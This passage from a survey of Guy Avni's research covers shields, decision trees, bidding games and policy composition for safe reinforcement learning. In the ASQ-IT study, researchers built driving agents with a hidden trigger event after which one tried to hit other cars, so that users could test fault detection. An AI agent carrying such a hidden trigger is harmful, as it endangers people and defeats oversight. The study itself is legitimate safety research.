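Because estimated probabilities can still be wrong, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a range that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield must meet the safety requirement even under the worst values in those ranges. Suppose the allowed chance of a crash is 0.1 and the next action carries a risk of at most 0.05. The shield permits the action only if the risk after a safe step can be kept below about 0.053. More data narrows the ranges and makes the shield less restrictive. In the experiments, shields built on single estimates sometimes broke the safety requirement. The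 method largely closes the gap between model and system for safety rules, but not for long-run averages such as waiting time.

Sometimes the designer's assumptions are wrong as well as the probabilities. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, considered a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane. The original shield relies on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together, and its behaviour is undefined if they do. Their program detects this, pauses the learning agent and weakens the assumption. If no shield can then meet the requirements, it weakens those too.

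Also in 2025, Anand, Nayak and colleagues, in *Follow the STARs*, extended shields to omega-regular objectives, such as the requirement that a robot return to a charging station again and again. Their shield modifies a policy that gives each action a probability. It counts the times the robot passes up a chance to make progress towards the station, raises the probability of the actions that would make progress as the count grows, and resets the count once the robot takes one. A user can change how strongly the shield raises these probabilities while the robot is running, whereas the 2019 shield's λ is fixed when the shield is built. The guarantee requires a correct map of the possible moves but not their probabilities.

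Anand and colleagues tested their shields on 383 random grids. With these shields, the robot visited the required places much more often than with a method that only added randomness to its actions, for a similar average reward. They considered the 2019 shield closely related but could not compare theirs with it because its software was not accessible. By 2025 the field was large enough for a review in *Communications of the ACM*, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, including Pranger.

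### Decision trees from a trained network

The 2019 shield does not use the controller's internal workings. In their next paper on learned controllers, Avni and his co-authors tried to use what the network had learned. *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues, 2020) calls the trained network the "wizard" and a simpler copy of it the "magic book". Avni's co-authors were Parand Alizadeh Alamdari, then at Sharif University of Technology in Iran, and Henzinger and Anna Lukina of IST Austria. The paper appeared at the 2020 conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design (FMCAD).

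The copy of the network is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the current state to reach an action. The team ran the network many times, recorded what it did in each state, and used standard methods to fit a tree to the records. They also used forests, in which several trees vote on the action. Formal verification software can handle such tests much more easily than the arithmetic of a neural network.

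Their example was a taxi that collects passengers on a 10-by-10 grid. There are always three passengers, and each one reappears at a random place after a pick-up, so the system has almost 100 million states. The network learned to collect as many passengers as possible. The team then used synthesis to construct a controller that must also reach a petrol station at least every 30 steps, a rule that was not part of the training.

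They did this with another game. The opponent reveals which group of states the taxi is in. Each group corresponds to one branch of the tree, and so to one suggested action. The controller earns a point whenever it follows the suggestion, but it must always obey the petrol rule. The solution is a controller that provably obeys the rule and otherwise follows the tree as closely as possible. The table gives the average number of passengers collected in 1,000 steps.

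| Source of the actions | Without the petrol rule | New controller with the petrol rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 159 | – |
| One tree of depth 10 | 147 | 122 |
| Forest of 5 trees of depth 6 | 154 | 96 |
| Forest of 100 trees of depth 10, built by boosting | 158 | – |

The trees imitated the network well. The new controllers collected fewer passengers, partly because they had to stop for petrol. An ordinary synthesised controller, however, would have collected none, because the rule does not require it to. A closer imitation did not always give a better controller, as the forest of five trees shows.

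The guarantee here is stronger than in the 2019 paper. The game allows everything that can happen on the grid, so the proof also holds for the full model of the taxi. A mistake in the tree may lose passengers, but it cannot make the taxi miss the petrol station. The finished controller also runs without the network, which is useful on devices with little computing power.

A second application depends on the tree being accurate. A bus has to travel between two stations without hitting a taxi that someone else controls. Ordinary synthesis finds no solution, because a hostile taxi could park at a station forever. If the taxi follows the tree, its moves are restricted, and the method finds a safe controller for the bus. The proof of safety does not cover a taxi driven by the network, which may act differently from the tree.

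The authors also compared their method with a shield by adding a wall that was absent in training. The shielded taxi got stuck, because the shield could only substitute an arbitrary action whenever the network's action would have driven it into the wall. The synthesised controller headed for areas where the forest's decision trees largely agreed, which were often near passengers, and the taxi got past the wall. The authors described this behaviour as inherently impossible for a shield. That is fair for a shield that only blocks forbidden moves, but the shields of Anand and colleagues also steer a robot towards places it must visit.

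Finally, the team used the tree to find faulty or puzzling runs. They specified a kind of run and its length, then used Z3, a program that finds solutions to logical constraints, to search for an example. They found runs in which the taxi hit the wall and others in which it circled for ever without collecting anyone, although neither fault had appeared in numerous simulations. They also searched for runs of 6 to 9 steps in which the taxi first collected a passenger who was not the closest. Z3 took between 0.25 and 0.49 seconds on average to find each of these, and between 77% and 90% of the runs it found for the tree were also runs of the network. When they gave Z3 the network itself, it failed to find a run of two steps in 20 minutes.

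The team used 1,200 such examples to build a tree small enough for a person to read, to try to explain which passenger the network collects first. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later used trees to show why a shield forbids certain actions. These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield itself.

Even if Z3 finds no fault in the tree, the network may still have one. A tree that always agreed with the network would solve this, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues expected it to be huge. They instead suggested a tree that proposes several actions in each state and always includes the network's choice, but left its construction to future work. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) found a way to turn certain networks into exactly equivalent trees while removing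 redundant branches. Verification became up to 21 times faster for a standard task in which a car must climb out of a valley, and up to twice as fast for one in which a cart balances a pole, though both tasks are much simpler than driving in traffic.

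## At the University of Haifa since about 2020

Avni moved to the University of Haifa at about the time the decision-tree paper came out. According to *Avni Guy, Dr*, a profile from Carmel, the university's commercial company, he received his doctorate in 2016 and spent four years as a postdoctoral researcher at IST Austria, so he would have started in Haifa in about 2020. Neither the profile nor his university web page gives an exact date. He has continued to study bidding games there and now also uses them in practice to let separately built policies share control of one system.

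### Policies that bid for control

A drone has to reach its destination and stay out of no-fly zones. Engineers usually build one policy that meets all such objectives. In *Auction-Based Scheduling*, Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan (2023) proposed building a separate policy for each of two objectives. At every step, the policies bid from limited budgets for the right to choose the next action, under the Richman rule. Two suppliers can build the policies without seeing each other's work, and if one objective changes, only one policy has to be replaced. The paper appeared at the TACAS conference in 2024. Kaushik Mallik was then at IST Austria and Suman Sadhukhan at Haifa.

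If the two policies' threshold budgets add up to less than 1, the designer can give each policy more than its threshold, and the resulting path meets both objectives.

For example, suppose the token starts at a and can go to b or e. From b it can go to c or d, and from e to f or g. The blue policy has to reach c, d or g, and the red policy has to reach d or f. By the averaging rule, blue needs more than 1/4 of the money and red more than 1/2. Blue bids 1/4 at a. If it wins, it moves the token to b, where both next vertices are its targets. If it loses, it receives at least 1/4, so it has more than half the money at e and can pay for the move to g. Red gains nothing from choosing the direction at a, so it bids 0 there and 1/2 at the next vertex. Together they bring the token to d, the only target they share. With fixed turns, if red moved first and blue second, blue could choose c or g, and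 red would miss its targets.

The thresholds are often too high for both policies to meet. If c is no longer a target for blue, for example, each policy needs more than half the money. Avni and his co-authors therefore also considered policies that can rely on each other to pursue their own objectives sensibly. A move from b to c now helps neither policy, so a sensible policy never makes it. Without that move, both thresholds fall to 1/4. On graphs where each vertex has at most two outgoing edges, this assumption always yields a suitable pair of policies if any path meets both objectives, and an algorithm can find the pair in polynomial time. Designers can also agree on an explicit contract between the policies, but this makes the policies less independent.

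The method could handle only two objectives because researchers had only studied bidding games with two players. It is also incomplete, since a path that meets both objectives may exist even when no suitable pair of bidding policies does.

### Random turns instead of auctions

In *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives*, Avni, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) replaced the auction with a random draw. At each step, a scheduler that uses no information about the graph or the objectives picks one policy to choose the next move. The number of objectives no longer matters. Mallik and Sadhukhan were again co-authors, along with K. S. Thejaswini, and the paper is among CAV's *Accepted Papers* for 2026.

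Their example is a robot that serves coffee in an office. It has to reach a place on the left and a place on the right, with two junctions between them. One policy always takes the shortest way left, and the other always takes the shortest way right. Each policy reaches its place when it runs alone. But if they strictly alternate and the robot starts at the right-hand junction, the first policy moves it to the left-hand junction, the second moves it back, and this repeats forever. The robot never reaches either place, even though both policies get endless turns. Giving each policy three turns in a row would solve the problem in this office, but not in a larger one. They proved that for every fixed order of turns, there is a graph and a pair of policies for which it fails.

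If a coin toss decides each turn, one policy will sooner or later get three turns in a row, which is enough to take the robot from one end to the other. The robot therefore reaches both places with probability 1 and keeps returning to them.

Some objectives require more than random turns. Depending on the kind of objective, the policies may also have to follow a common rule or exchange information.

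| Kind of objective | Example | What the policies need |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Never enter a certain room | The policy whose turn it is must know which next steps are safe for all the others |
| Büchi | Visit the charging station again and again | No information about turns, but the expected time to the next visit must stay below a fixed limit |
| Co-Büchi | From some point on, stay in a permitted area | Each policy must know when it had the turn |
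| Parity | Any omega-regular objective | Each policy must know which policy had the turn |

Safety objectives are the strictest case because a single wrong step violates them. If one policy must avoid a room that another is free to enter, a random scheduler will eventually let the other policy enter it. The policies therefore share their sets of safe actions before each move, and the one whose turn it is picks an action that appears in all the sets. This works if, whenever each objective can still be met separately after the path so far, they can also all be met together.

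For Büchi objectives, the danger is a policy that waits longer and longer between visits to its target. It might move there only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This works when the policy runs alone, but with random turns the robot may be elsewhere at those steps, and there is a real chance that the visits will stop. A policy with finite memory cannot keep lengthening its waits, so it is enough for all designers to use finite memory. Such a rule is called a convention because the designers agree on it before they know the graph or the objectives.

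Finite memory is not enough for co-Büchi objectives. Suppose one policy's objective requires the robot to settle on the left, while the other's allows it to settle at either end. If the second policy steers right, the two will keep moving the robot back and forth. Under the convention for this case, each policy randomly picks a route that ends in a loop satisfying its objective, and picks another whenever the robot leaves that route. With probability 1, the policies eventually settle on the same route. For parity objectives, each policy makes similar guesses about the rules that all the others follow, so it needs information about which policy's turn it was.

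On a strongly connected graph, these conventions work for any number of objectives, provided some path can meet them all, whereas auction-based scheduling fails for most pairs of co-Büchi objectives. However, Avni and his co-authors expect that the time the policies take to agree may grow exponentially with the size of the system, and they left faster methods to future work. Their results are theoretical, so it is unclear how long a real robot would have to wait.

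### Whole coins and more players

In practice, auctions need a smallest coin, and Avni and Sadhukhan have developed much of the theory for that case. For parity objectives, they showed that the threshold budgets follow a rounded version of the averaging rule. The problem of finding these budgets is therefore in both NP and coNP, even when the budgets are very large, whereas earlier algorithms needed exponential time. In *Mean-payoff and Energy Discrete-Bidding Games*, Avni and Sadhukhan (2025) showed that with whole coins, unlike with arbitrarily small bids, the initial budgets can affect the long-run average payoff even on a strongly connected graph. In one small game with a single coin, Max gets 3/2 if he starts with the coin and 1/4 if Min does.

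In July 2026, Avni and Fatima Murra, also at Haifa, published the first study of bidding games with more than two players, *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026). In these games, the highest bidder pays her bid in equal parts to the other players. One example shows why such games had seemed unpromising: Player 1 has 3 coins and must win one of two biddings against two allies who have 8 coins between them.

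- If the allies have 4 coins each, one of them bids 4 and wins. The payment leaves Player 1 with 5 coins and the other ally with 6, so the other ally wins the second bidding.
- If one ally has all 8 coins and bids 4, Player 1 again ends up with 5, but the allies now have 4 and 2. Player 1 wins the second bidding.

Player 1's budget is the same in both cases, so no threshold budget can determine who wins. But with whole coins, a game has only finitely many positions, so Avni and Murra could use a different kind of proof. They showed that when the players form two coalitions, one coalition always has a winning strategy, provided fixed orders of the players determine who wins ties and who gets any leftover coins. They also proved that when each player has her own objective, which she either meets or misses, there is always a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

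These games extend auction-based scheduling to three or more objectives. Computing the winner may be slow, though, because the problem is PSPACE-hard even when the budgets are small and the objective is only to reach a target.

### Combining learned policies

The methods above assume that the designer has a description of the system. Avni also worked with Florent Delgrange of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and four others on cases where a program can explore the details only in a simulator. They presented *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* at the 2025 AAMAS conference. An earlier version is *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024).

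Reinforcement learning works poorly when rewards are rare. If a robot gets a reward only for leaving a large building, it will hardly ever find the exit by trying random moves. Synthesis can plan a long route, but it needs a model of the building. Delgrange and his co-authors used reinforcement learning to train policies for single rooms, each of which gets the robot out through a certain door without hitting an obstacle. They then used synthesis to build a planner that picks a door each time the robot enters a room. The planner has to remember only which room the robot came from.

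To choose well, the planner needs to know how likely each policy is to succeed, and the neural networks are too large to analyse directly. The team therefore trained a small model of the room together with each policy. The model groups similar states and predicts which group comes next. The policy's value is its chance of success, reduced by a factor γ for every step it takes. The difference between its value in the model and in the real room is at most

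(prediction error × average length of a run) ÷ (1 − γ)

The prediction error lies between 0 and 1, and the team can estimate it from simulations. This makes the guarantee "probably approximately correct", which means it holds with a chosen high probability, up to a small margin.

They tested the method in grids of rooms, each with 20 by 20 cells, where moving adversaries cost the agent lives. A standard deep learning method could not find a policy that reached the target in a grid of nine rooms, even with extra rewards for getting closer. For the new method, the team trained only four policies for this grid, one for each direction, and used them in every room. They then reused the same policies in larger grids. The table gives averages over 30 runs, with γ = 0.99.

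| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Success rate | Value predicted by the model | Value observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The success rates show that policies for single rooms can be useful in a grid almost three times as large as the one used for training, although the method almost always failed in the largest grid. In four of the five rows, the predictions are more than 20 times too high, although the paper describes them as close to the observed values. The guarantee does not help much either. The prediction errors for the four policies were between 0.48 and 0.78, so the formula allows a difference of at least 48 between two values that can never exceed 1. The paper lists tighter bounds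 as future work.

### Asking what a trained agent does

Avni's work with Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir of the Technion, in Haifa, is meant for people who want to understand a trained agent without reading proofs. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool that finds video clips of an agent in response to a user's query. The tool resembles the trigger querying in Avni's first paper, but it needs only recordings of the agent in a simulator, not a model of the system being queried.

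One of the agents drives a car on a four-lane highway. A user picks conditions from drop-down menus, for example that the agent starts the clip in lane 1 behind another car, is no longer behind a car at some point, and ends in lane 4. The menus allow 30,000 queries. The system translates each query into a formula of temporal logic, and then into a finite automaton. It runs the automaton forwards through the recording to find where a matching clip ends, and a reversed automaton backwards to find where the clip starts. The search took about 0.2 seconds on average, less time than making the video.

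The menus resulted from pilot studies in which people could type their queries freely. They wrote queries that were too vague for a formal system, such as "The Frog can jump longer", about an agent that plays the video game Frogger.

The first user study tested whether people without training in logic could use the menus. The team recruited 40 people online and excluded two who finished unusually fast. After about ten minutes of training, the participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with four options, in which they matched queries with clips or descriptions. They did better than chance on all six, and about 90% answered correctly on four of them. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. The participants found the system effective but gave it neutral ratings for efficiency.

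The second study tested whether the system helps people find faults. The team built agents that drove normally until a certain event, such as being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then changed their behaviour. One began trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to identify the event. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips that an existing method, HIGHLIGHTS, had selected as important. The students first chose from four possible events, then suggested and tested explanations for a second agent's fault.

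Amitai and his co-authors reported better results with ASQ-IT and saw its users form and test their own hypotheses. The groups had only eight and five people, so this is weak evidence that the system is better, but the interviews show how people used it. One participant watched 12 clips in which the agent moved from lane 4 to lane 1, decided that this was the fault, and did not check the last option. Users can also stop too early, then, and a set of clips cannot prove that a fault never occurs elsewhere.

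### Funding and service

The Israel Science Foundation supported some of this work through grant 1679/21. The paper by Delgrange and colleagues and the decoupled-planning paper both acknowledge the grant. Avni is almost certainly its holder, since he is the only Israel-based author on either paper.

Avni has also helped run the International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which brings together researchers in formal methods and AI. He was one of seven editors of its 2024 proceedings, and the University of Haifa lists the preface among his publications. According to SAIV's *2nd CfP* (2026), he and Christian Schilling of Aalborg University, a co-author of the paper on rooms, chaired the programme of the 2026 meeting in Lisbon. The meeting also hosted a competition for programs that verify neural networks. The proceedings contain 17 full papers and 4 competition contributions, chosen from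 34 submissions, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's page *AI Verification*.

In May 2026, Avni gave a talk titled *Bidding Games: Theory and Applications* to economists at Bar-Ilan University. It covered bidding with whole coins and was to include decoupled planning if time allowed. He has made no known public statements on AI safety, risk or policy.
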